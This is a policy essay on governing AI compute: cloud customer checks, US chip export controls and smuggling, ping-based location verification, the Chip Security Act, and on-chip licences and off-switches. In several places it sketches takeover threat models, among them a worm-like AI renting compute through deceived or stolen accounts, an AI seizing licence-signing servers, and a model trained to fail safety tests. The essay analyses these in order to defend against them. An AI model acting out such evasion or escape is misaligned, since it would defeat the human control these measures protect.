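The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule in November without waiting for Congress. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) controls the chips instead of the cloud service. Anyone who sends advanced chips to an overseas data centre now needs a licence if they know it will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving such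 companies must identify their end users. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, which adds up hours, this one measures capacity at one moment. At the rate used above, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a customer could stay below the threshold at each of several unconnected ones. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, so a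 data centre operator that relies on the exemption has to know something about what its customers are running.

The November rule applies to overseas data centres, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap. But neither measure would require cloud companies to check American customers, and the 2024 proposal would not have either. These rules sort customers mainly by nationality, which has little to do with whether an AI system might escape human control.

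### Hidden projects and AI customers

If all major cloud providers applied Egan and Heim's checks and pooled their records, a company secretly training a frontier model on rented chips would probably attract attention before the training finished. Regulators could also use billing records to independently check the figures that known developers report. A sudden rise in one customer's chip-hours might warn a government that a project was pulling ahead of its rivals.

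But a concentrated takeover would be more likely to start at one of the leading developers, and governments know who they are. Some also own their chips. Google DeepMind trains on Google's hardware, so no outside provider can check the customer or report its computing hours. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep similar records of their own internal use, though they think this would probably need a new executive order. Without that extension, the scheme would cover OpenAI when it rents from Microsoft but would leave out Google. Customers could also move to countries without such checks, so Egan and Heim want an international body like the one that sets standards against money laundering.

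The customer might also be an AI system. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out compute to copy itself. They would require every customer to be a legitimate legal entity. A compute threshold is almost useless against such a model, because 30 copies on 30 chips each would take almost nine years to use 69 million chip-hours.

A light check on every account would help more. Egan and Heim suggest such a tier under the 2021 order, with full checks only for the largest customers. An escaped system could still get around the light check by paying or deceiving a person with a clean record, or by using a stolen account whose owner had already passed. Identity checks would therefore make it harder for an AI system to rent compute, and would sometimes give investigators a real person to question, but they would not reliably stop it.

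### Many lawful customers

Identity checks would do very little to prevent a gradual distributed takeover. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the companies and governments that hand over their work to AI are lawful customers with real addresses and legitimate purposes. A bank that rents 500 chips to run loan-approval agents would pass every check, and so would its competitors. The provider would learn who the customer was, but not how much authority the customer had given its agents. Egan and Heim leave large-scale inference outside their proposal, though they say governments might monitor it in future.

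Pooled records could at least show how fast total use of AI agents was growing. If providers reported roughly how much compute went to running AI agents in each industry, a government would have an early measure of how much work people were handing over to them. The government would still need another policy to slow the change.

The power to suspend customers might matter more in a sudden distributed takeover. If agents from several developers began working together against people, providers that knew which accounts ran them could shut them off. Competing providers would have to act together quickly. A shutdown would also do more harm as hospitals, banks and power companies came to depend on the same agents.

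### Costs, and cloud companies that also develop AI

Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost little, because it would affect only a few customers of a few well-resourced providers. This seems right for the customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 69 million chip-hours cost about $139 million, and even a $1 million identity check would add less than 1%. Banking is a less encouraging precedent. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, though they have to check far more customers.

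The costs would be harder for small providers to bear. A company with a single data centre needs much the same lawyers and software as Amazon but has fewer customers to pay for them. The November rule already applies to operators with fewer than a thousand advanced chips. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider serving the affected Chinese customers separately from other customers. A large cloud company can set aside a building for these customers, but a small one might have to turn them away.

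Penalties could improve compliance, but they could also make providers too cautious. American banks widely ignored their reporting duties until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 and reporting rose sharply. Egan and Heim conclude that fines for cloud companies should be large enough to hurt them financially. But if a provider can be fined for accepting the wrong customer and loses only a sale by refusing a legitimate one, it will tend to refuse customers it is unsure about. This would harm a new developer with unusual investors more than an established one.

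Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI and also rent compute to other developers. Each already knows what its own customers use. With pooled records, each could also see what those customers rent elsewhere, and a sudden increase might give advance notice of a competitor's next model. If providers also had to ask customers about their plans, they would learn still more. The effect on the number of capable developers would probably be small if a government agency held the pooled records and told providers only whether a customer had crossed the threshold. The effect could be considerable if the largest cloud companies held the records themselves and could refuse to serve a rival, with no right of appeal.

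## Export controls and tracking the location of AI chips

Once a company has sold a chip abroad, it cannot cut off the user as a cloud provider can, and it may not know which country the chip is in. The US government requires licences to export advanced AI chips, and Congress is close to passing a law that would make exporters check where the chips end up. Export controls have probably affected who gets compute more than any other policy so far. But their stated purpose is to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China, which is a different goal from keeping AI systems under human control.

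### American policy from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower connections, and a year later the government rewrote the rule to cover those too.

In January 2025 the "diffusion rule" extended the limits to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Most other countries faced a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, though trusted companies could get more. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

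Since then, the administration has made policy through separate decisions. In 2025 it licensed the sale of some weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025). The January 2026 rule went further by allowing case-by-case licences for the H200, which has the same raw computing power as the H100 and more memory. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. The administration negotiates deals with friendly countries instead of setting caps. In November 2025 it allowed state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each.

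Few of the H200s have reached their intended buyers. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that H200 sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's push to make its own chips. The Hong Kong stockpile supports the second point, since a government that wants a domestic chip industry has reason to turn away foreign chips even when its companies need them.

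### The case for a lead

American politicians are open about what the controls are for. "This is about winning the AI Arms Race," said Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument in more detail in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a cheap and capable model, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that the cost of a given capability had been falling for years, and that companies spend the savings on better models. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to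 have that many chips, and thought that whether Chinese companies did would depend mainly on export controls.

Amodei feared that if both countries had such AI, China could put more of its talent and capital into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China lacked the chips, the United States and its allies might have the most powerful AI to themselves for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, that temporary lead might become a lasting one.

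Amodei treats the loop that Chan and colleagues describe as a reason for the controls. Holding back only the followers also makes a single dominant system more likely, but Amodei was writing about countries and expected several American companies to be at the frontier.

In another essay a few months later, Amodei added the safety argument that democracies with a lead of a year or two could spend part of it learning how AI models work inside before building the most powerful ones. This seems the best reason to think export controls might make an AI takeover less likely. The argument works only if those in the lead slow down, and American developers are also racing each other. A company two years ahead of its nearest Chinese rival but two months ahead of its nearest American one has only two months to spare, unless the American companies agree to slow down together.

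### How many chips get through

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, that would be about 2% of the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025, but more than a quarter of what OpenAI had. So smuggling makes little difference to the world's total compute, but it could matter a lot to whether China has a serious contender. It would matter less if the chips were scattered among many buyers.

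Smugglers benefit from a long sales chain. A chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Typically, a shell company in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other chips to Chinese universities. It also examines the ownership of an importer that had handled $4.6 billion worth of chips.

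Nobody knows the true total. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum, and researchers at Epoch AI and the think tank CNAS have built statistical models to estimate the rest. The answer depends heavily on the share that stays hidden. If known schemes moved *K* chips and a share *h* of all smuggling is undetected, the total is

*K* ÷ (1 − *h*).

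Jacob Feldgoise, whom Tavenner interviewed, gives 50% and 90% as examples of how much chip smuggling could be hidden. If the known schemes moved a hypothetical 100,000 chips, the total would be 200,000 with half of smuggling hidden and a million with 90% hidden.

There is now much less doubt that large-scale smuggling happens. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he acknowledged to senators on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Even so, the stockpile in Hong Kong is larger than the estimate for two years of smuggling, so US licensing and Chinese import decisions may matter more than smuggling.

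American officials have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Reason. These devices help trace a particular shipment, but checking hundreds of thousands of chips for years after their sale requires a cheaper method.

### Measuring distance with a ping

In ping-based location verification, a trusted computer called a landmark server sends a chip a short message. The chip signs the message with a secret cryptographic key built into its hardware and sends it back. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and measures how long the round trip took. No signal in a fibre-optic cable can travel faster than about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most

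200 × *t* ÷ 2 = 100*t* km

from the server. A 10-millisecond reply means the chip is within 1,000 km.

The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. The owner could also delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive before the signal has had time to travel. A ping can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away.

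Suppose an exporter says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and officials have a landmark server in neighbouring Singapore. A reply from the chips within 10 milliseconds would rule out all of mainland China. If smugglers had moved the chips to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, no reply could arrive in less than 26 milliseconds. The test is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, and ordinary network delays could easily push a chip that hasn't been moved over that limit.

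IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the method's precision at 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. GPS is far more precise, but its signals often do not reach inside data centres, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Pings could probably run on existing chips with new software. IAPS expected such a system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer also attributes to IAPS a higher estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 new servers at $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

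A capable adversary could still defeat the system. Some versions estimate distance from typical internet delays instead of the physical limit, so an owner with a private, uncongested cable could make a chip seem closer than it is. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a chain of radio links could in principle cut the reply time for a chip in Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds. If someone extracted a chip's secret key, a device in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China.

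A smuggler's simplest option is to keep the chip off the internet. Avellar notes in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that pings also reveal little about chips in transit or storage. The system would therefore mostly produce a list of chips that had stopped responding to pings. Some of these would be broken or still in boxes, but if 5,000 chips sold to one distributor all stopped responding, investigators would know to visit that distributor, though the chips might already be running in China by then.

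### CSET's comparison of methods

In a 2026 study, Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways of checking a chip's location. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

They applied these criteria to five kinds of methods: physical inspections, mail inspections, video inspections, inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings, and methods that infer a chip's position from the networks it connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others failed on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. For example, an owner can stage a video inspection.

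The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. CSET concludes that the best system would probably rely on pings and add a small number of physical inspections.

Inspectors can detect smuggling by checking a small share of the chips sold, if they choose which ones to check at random. Suppose a company bought 1,000 servers and secretly resold 50 of them. If inspectors pick 60 serial numbers at random from the sales record and ask to see those servers, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one missing. The visit has to come without much warning, or the company could borrow replacements or remove evidence.

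The simulations are a good reason to prefer pings to inspections, but they don't measure how much smuggling either would prevent, because that depends on how smugglers respond. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added cost could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many and that pings have serious limitations. Officials also have to act on the leads, and BIS has few people to do so.

### The Chip Security Act

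The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to enable reliable checks for illegal diversion, though only "to the maximum extent practicable" with techniques already feasible when the Act passes.

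The department could choose among several mechanisms, including pings, periodic on-site audits and statements by the companies themselves. The law could therefore be implemented weakly, since company statements would be almost useless against smugglers and the Act does not require audits to be random. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that periodic audits give a company time to move evidence, and compares them unfavourably with nuclear inspections.

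Rehman also criticises the deadlines. The 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement, half the time that the committee's text allows. The department would also have a year to issue a rule requiring reports to BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there were signs of tampering. It would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the Act became law this month, basic checks might not begin until December 2027, and stronger ones might not begin until December 2030. On Amodei's 2025 timetable, the most consequential systems would exist before either date.

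Cost is not a serious obstacle for the government. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that carrying out the committee's version would cost $12 million through 2031.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other trade groups called the bill's tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association described the requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

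Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November, however, that Nvidia's own representatives had told him chip tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), citing an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that they said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

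Other evidence makes Foster's account plausible. Researchers have demonstrated ping-based checks on H100s, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia also has monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Neither the demonstration nor Fleet Intelligence shows that the technology would withstand determined smugglers, and Fleet Intelligence looks closer to the inventory software that CSET found insecure than to a ping system. But they make it hard to argue that the basic requirement is infeasible.

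The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. On 3 December he endorsed adding a group of chip bills to it, according to Faisal and a Politico report. The final text had not appeared by 4 December. Nvidia, with White House support, got a different chip measure removed from last year's defence bill, so inclusion is likely but not certain.

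Two other bills would accompany the Chip Security Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Unlike the Chip Security Act, these bills would directly reduce the compute that China can lawfully buy or make for itself.

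### Holding back rivals but not the leader

Export controls, if they work, make a Chinese project less likely to produce the first dominant AI system, but they do nothing to stop an American project from producing one. The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so a company could install a million chips in Texas without having any obligations under it. If an American system tried to take over, effective controls would also leave China with less compute to resist it.

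How much it matters that export controls weaken Chinese developers depends on the other American developers. The controls do not change the rough balance of compute among the leading American developers. If that balance lasts, each has close rivals that could respond to a takeover attempt. If one pulled away from the rest, a strong Chinese competitor might be the only remaining check, and the controls would have weakened it. Export controls seem more likely to change where a dominant system might emerge than to prevent one, unless the leaders use the extra time the controls give them for safety work.

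IAPS suggests that regulators could also use location data to look for large groups of chips in one area, which might reveal an undeclared training cluster. This would help a government worried about a secret project. But finding a chip with no prior record of where it should be is much harder than confirming that it is not in China, and the IAPS report leaves several technical problems with this use unsolved. The Chip Security Act would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

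### What a location does not reveal

A company that export controls are meant to exclude can still use chips in permitted locations by renting them remotely. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that a US agency was mapping such rentals in August, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could serve an American company's local customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping would return the same result in both cases, so telling them apart requires customer checks, such as those in the November rule.

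Location data, like identity checks, would do little to prevent a gradual distributed takeover, because lawful customers would be using the chips in permitted countries. If the takeover were sudden, location records might help governments find the data centres involved.

Export controls also do little to reduce the world's total compute, at least while demand exceeds what factories can make. If Nvidia cannot sell a chip in China, it can sell it in Texas or Abu Dhabi, where the chip can run just as many agents. The controls also do not stop models from spreading once developers publish the weights. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smaller models, which were built without needing the most advanced chips, gain value as companies adopt them for specific tasks.

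The controls may also increase the pressure to automate. A government that describes AI as an arms race will find it hard to tell its own companies to keep slower human managers in charge. This effect is difficult to measure, and the United States and China would be rivals without any chip rules. But the gradual takeover Critch describes depends on countries being unable to agree to slow down, and the Chinese government has already denounced the latest chip bills as a threat to global supply chains.

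### A second supply chain

China's own chip industry is the biggest long-term problem for the controls. Unreliable access to foreign chips gives Chinese companies more reason to buy domestic ones and the government more reason to subsidise them. CSET finds that Chinese makers of chip-manufacturing equipment continued to gain market share in 2025, though lithography remains one of their weakest areas. In 2025 Transformer mentioned reported plans to triple Chinese production of AI chips the following year, but judged Chinese chips still far behind American ones in quality and scale.

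Tracking could add to this pressure if it makes foreign buyers distrust American chips. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, warns in Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that mandatory tracking could backfire if the goal is to preserve American dominance in AI. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips are secure. Nvidia replied that they contain no "kill switches" or back doors, and ping-based tracking requires neither. That may not reassure buyers who suspect that the US government will require more later, especially since Foster plans a bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

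The controls are not the only reason for China's effort to make its own chips. Tang and Tran saw no sign that allowing H200 sales had slowed that effort, so selling more chips would not necessarily keep China dependent on American suppliers. Still, the controls make every Chinese chip more valuable to its buyer.

A large Chinese supply chain would also make compute harder to govern, because supply would be less concentrated. Huawei has no duty to put American tracking software on its products or report its sales to Washington. A treaty based on a registry of all AI chips would then need Chinese chipmakers to take part, and their government has spent years trying to escape American control of its chip supply.

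For now, the controls leave fewer companies able to build advanced AI, mainly by holding back those in China, but this effect may reverse over time. The diffusion rule would have gone further by capping chip exports to most of the world, whereas the present deals favour countries with money and good relations with Washington. If China eventually produces competitive chips in quantity, it could sell them to countries that the United States refuses to supply. More developers would then have large amounts of compute that American officials could not count or cut off.

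## Meters, licences and off-switches built into chips

A location check can reveal that a chip has gone missing, but it cannot stop the chip from working. Several proposed on-chip mechanisms could stop it. The simplest starting point is a meter that counts the work a chip does. A licence lets the chip work only while some authority permits it. A more ambitious design adds a second processor that enforces rules about what the AI chip may compute. If most of the world's AI chips carried such controls, the authority could halt one enormous cluster or thousands of small ones without finding them first.

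### Running on a licence

If an off-switch relies on sending the chip a shutdown signal, the chip's owner could block the signal by disconnecting the chip from the internet and shielding it from radio. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission.

When this chip powers on, its allowance is zero. It generates a long random number, and the owner passes the number to the authority. If the authority approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key, which the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit. If the signature is genuine, the chip adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when the allowance reaches zero, essential parts of the chip stop working.

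Each licence needs a fresh number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The public key can verify signatures but not create them, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds nothing that would help forge a licence.

Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that would use security hardware already in AI chips. Each licence lets a specific chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, a week of continuous work takes about 9 × 10^14 cycles. This version would be quicker to introduce, but an attacker might defeat it by breaking a single component.

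In both versions the allowance is a set amount of computation, so after a halt is ordered the chips stop only once they have used it up. With week-long licences, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform another 2.4 × 10^25 operations after the authority stopped signing new ones, more than twice the EU's training threshold. Daily licences would shorten the delay, but a network failure of more than a day would stop the chips too. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup.

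An unlicensed chip can keep running slowly instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, by Samar Ansari, describes a version from the think tank RAND in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. RAND compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features after purchase.

### Three designs

Ansari compares three ways to build a meter or a licence check into a chip. Petrie's off-switch consists of thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a minor but essential function, such as routing data left or right. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them.

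The blocks have no protective casing, however. Ansari also thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once designers add defences against attacks that disturb a chip's power supply or extract information from its power use. Petrie's main design stores no secrets on the chip, which makes the second kind of attack less worrying. The budget could also grow, since blocks three times as large would still take up only about 1.5% of the chip's transistors.

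*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes the second design, known as FlexHEG. It places the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which handles everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats the guarantee processor gets past every control on that device. Ansari found no published work on how much the extra processor would slow the chip down.

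The cheapest design would adapt counters that chips already have. An H100 can count its floating-point operations and memory accesses and measure its power consumption, and a manufacturer could add logic to stop the chip at a limit set by a licence. But the counters are meant for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari judges this design the weakest against a determined opponent.

Ansari suggests using the counters first, to regulate cooperative companies domestically, and using enclosed processors for international agreements. That seems sensible, because a cloud company that already reports its customers' usage has little reason to attack its own chips, while a government secretly breaking a treaty would have a strong reason to do so.

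### Rules about what a chip computes

A basic licence permits any job, but a guarantee processor could also check the job itself by attaching a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how much computation went into it. If three groups of chips contributed 4, 3 and 2 × 10^25 operations to a model, their processors could add these up to 9 × 10^25 and certify only that the total was below 10^26. The developer would not have to reveal the exact figure or anything about the model's design. Regulators would have an independent measurement, which today's threshold laws lack.

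A developer could also prove that it had *not* trained a forbidden model. It would produce receipts for everything its chips had done, including idle time, and show that the receipts accounted for the data centre's full capacity.

The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. For example, it could stop a training run at a set number of operations, or block further training until the model passed an automated test. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could run them, which would make it harder for an AI system to escape by copying itself to chips without controls.

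Some rules are much harder to automate. As Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, a processor cannot detect whether someone searching for software flaws intends to fix or exploit them. A developer might evade a limit on model size by building several smaller models and combining their outputs, or evade a safety test by training the model to perform badly on it. A limit on operations is therefore a more realistic rule for the first such chips than a ban on "dangerous" models.

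### What engineers have built so far

Ansari reviewed proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and consolidated them into 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification or enforcement. Ansari rated each mechanism as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Ansari then assessed how well each would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two countries, a multilateral treaty, and voluntary action by industry.

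The mechanisms a treaty most needs are rated the least mature. On-chip meters, FlexHEG and embedded off-switches still need research and development. Using several parties' cryptographic keys to jointly control training runs is speculative and has no prototype. The main exception is physical inspection, which a treaty also needs and which could begin now. The ratings are one researcher's reading of public documents, and secret or commercial work may be further along. But in April 2026 Ansari found that neither Petrie's blocks nor a FlexHEG device had reached fabrication or physical attack testing, so the mechanisms a treaty most needs do seem to be immature.

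Prototypes of some of the parts exist. Forzani's *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026) implements a kill switch in the design code for two GPUs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. A trusted monitor sends an authenticated message, and the circuit disables the GPU or slows it down. The cryptographic circuit would add less than a millionth to the area of a GPU, and checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond at 1.5 billion cycles a second. This is far quicker than waiting for a licence to run out, but it only works if the message reaches the chip. Petrie's design avoids that weakness, and a chip could combine the two designs.

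Others are working on physical protection. At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, researchers presented a way to use commercially available products to destroy a GPU when someone tampers with it. A company called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a recruitment post by jonathan h. Protocol Labs lists another team that has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware meant to enforce policies locally.

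Nvidia has extended confidential computing from single chips to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs. This removes one obstacle to verifying large jobs, but verifying a training run on 100,000 GPUs would still require combining evidence from about 1,400 racks.

These parts still need testing by people trying to break them. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan for a government-funded institute to attack the company's verification equipment. The institute would not show Lucid its test plan in advance and would publish negative results too.

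### Up to eight years, and the chips already sold

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them. If work began in earnest now, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. AI may speed up the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and owners would have to replace their old ones.

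The opportunity to require these controls may not last. A mandate is practical because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. No American law requires an off-switch, and the Chip Security Act would not change that. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act cannot be read as requiring a kill switch.

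Chips already sold would remain outside the system. Petrie cites an analysis that found the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every ten months. If that continued and every new chip had an off-switch, old chips would supply half of all computing power after ten months and less than 4% after four years.

But that 4% would be a very large amount of compute. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025. If the world had that many when the mandate began, most of them might still work four years later. Together they would be nearly twelve times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A halt could cover 96% of the world's compute and still leave enough for several frontier projects, if somebody could gather the old chips.

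The authority would therefore need to track old chips as well as license new ones. For this reason, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine hardware limits with a chip registry and production controls, and warn that the system could collapse if any one of them were missing. Firmware updates might add weaker controls to some existing chips, but owners could decline them.

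Monitoring equipment outside the chip is another option for old hardware. *Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) looks for ways an operator could prove that a cluster had run no undeclared jobs. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the cluster's network traffic and checking random samples. These methods could reveal a violation, but somebody would still have to switch the cluster off.

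### Who holds the signing keys

*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority. If one government held the key, it could act quickly in an emergency, but it could also shut down the data centres of a rival or a critic. Foreign buyers would have good reason to avoid such chips.

If the manufacturer held the key, Nvidia could decide whether its customers, some of whom design competing chips, can keep using hardware they have paid for. It might be slow to halt customers about to place another large order, and its own government could require it to withhold licences.

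Nvidia does not want the power to switch off chips remotely. According to The Decoder, it argues that a central switch would attract attackers and be especially dangerous in chips used for healthcare or aviation. It also points to the Clipper chip, a US attempt in the 1990s to build government access into encrypted communications, which failed after critical security flaws emerged. The comparison is imperfect because a licensing authority would not need to read anyone's data, but the warning about attackers is serious.

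Theft of the keys that sign licences is especially serious if the attacker might be an AI system. Petrie's calculations assume a million chips, each with 1,000 blocks that need two licences a day, or 2 billion signatures a day in total. No human could review them individually, so software would have to sign them. An AI system that took over the signing servers could keep its own chips running and shut down everyone else's. Petrie recommends dividing control among independent parties, so that a thief would need several keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

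Dividing control also changes who can shut chips down. If the United States, China and an international agency each held a key, and chips needed two of the three signatures to keep running, any two holders could stop them by refusing to sign, but no single holder could.

For illustration, assume that each holder has a 10% chance of refusing to sign for a bad reason, such as hurting a rival. Assume also that in a real emergency, each has a 30% chance of continuing to sign when it should stop. If the holders decide independently, the results are:

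| Signatures needed to keep running | Refusals needed to halt | Chance of a wrongful halt | Chance that an urgent halt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only key holder's | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 66% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 27% | 2.7% |

If two of three signatures are required, a wrongful halt takes at least two bad refusals, and the probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. This rule does better than a single key on both counts. Requiring all three signatures makes an urgent halt very likely to succeed, but lets any one holder threaten to shut down everyone's chips.

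The advantage depends on the key holders being independent. If the agency always sided with the United States, the United States would in effect have two keys and could halt China's chips whenever it liked.

Under the licence rule, the chips stop if the holders cannot agree and fewer than two sign. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a different arrangement for FlexHEG devices. The chips follow a shared set of rules, and major states must all sign any change. Each version of the rules expires after, say, three months, but a majority can extend it, so no single state can shut down the system by refusing to sign.

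This protects each state from rules the others might impose, but it could badly delay a halt. If two of three states wanted to stop all large training runs immediately, the third could veto the new rule. The other two could refuse to extend the old one, but if everyone had installed it the week before, the chips could keep running for almost three months. A one-month lifetime would shorten the wait, but any two states could then threaten the third with a shutdown every month. One possible compromise would let any state pause the chips for a few days but require a second state's agreement to continue the pause.

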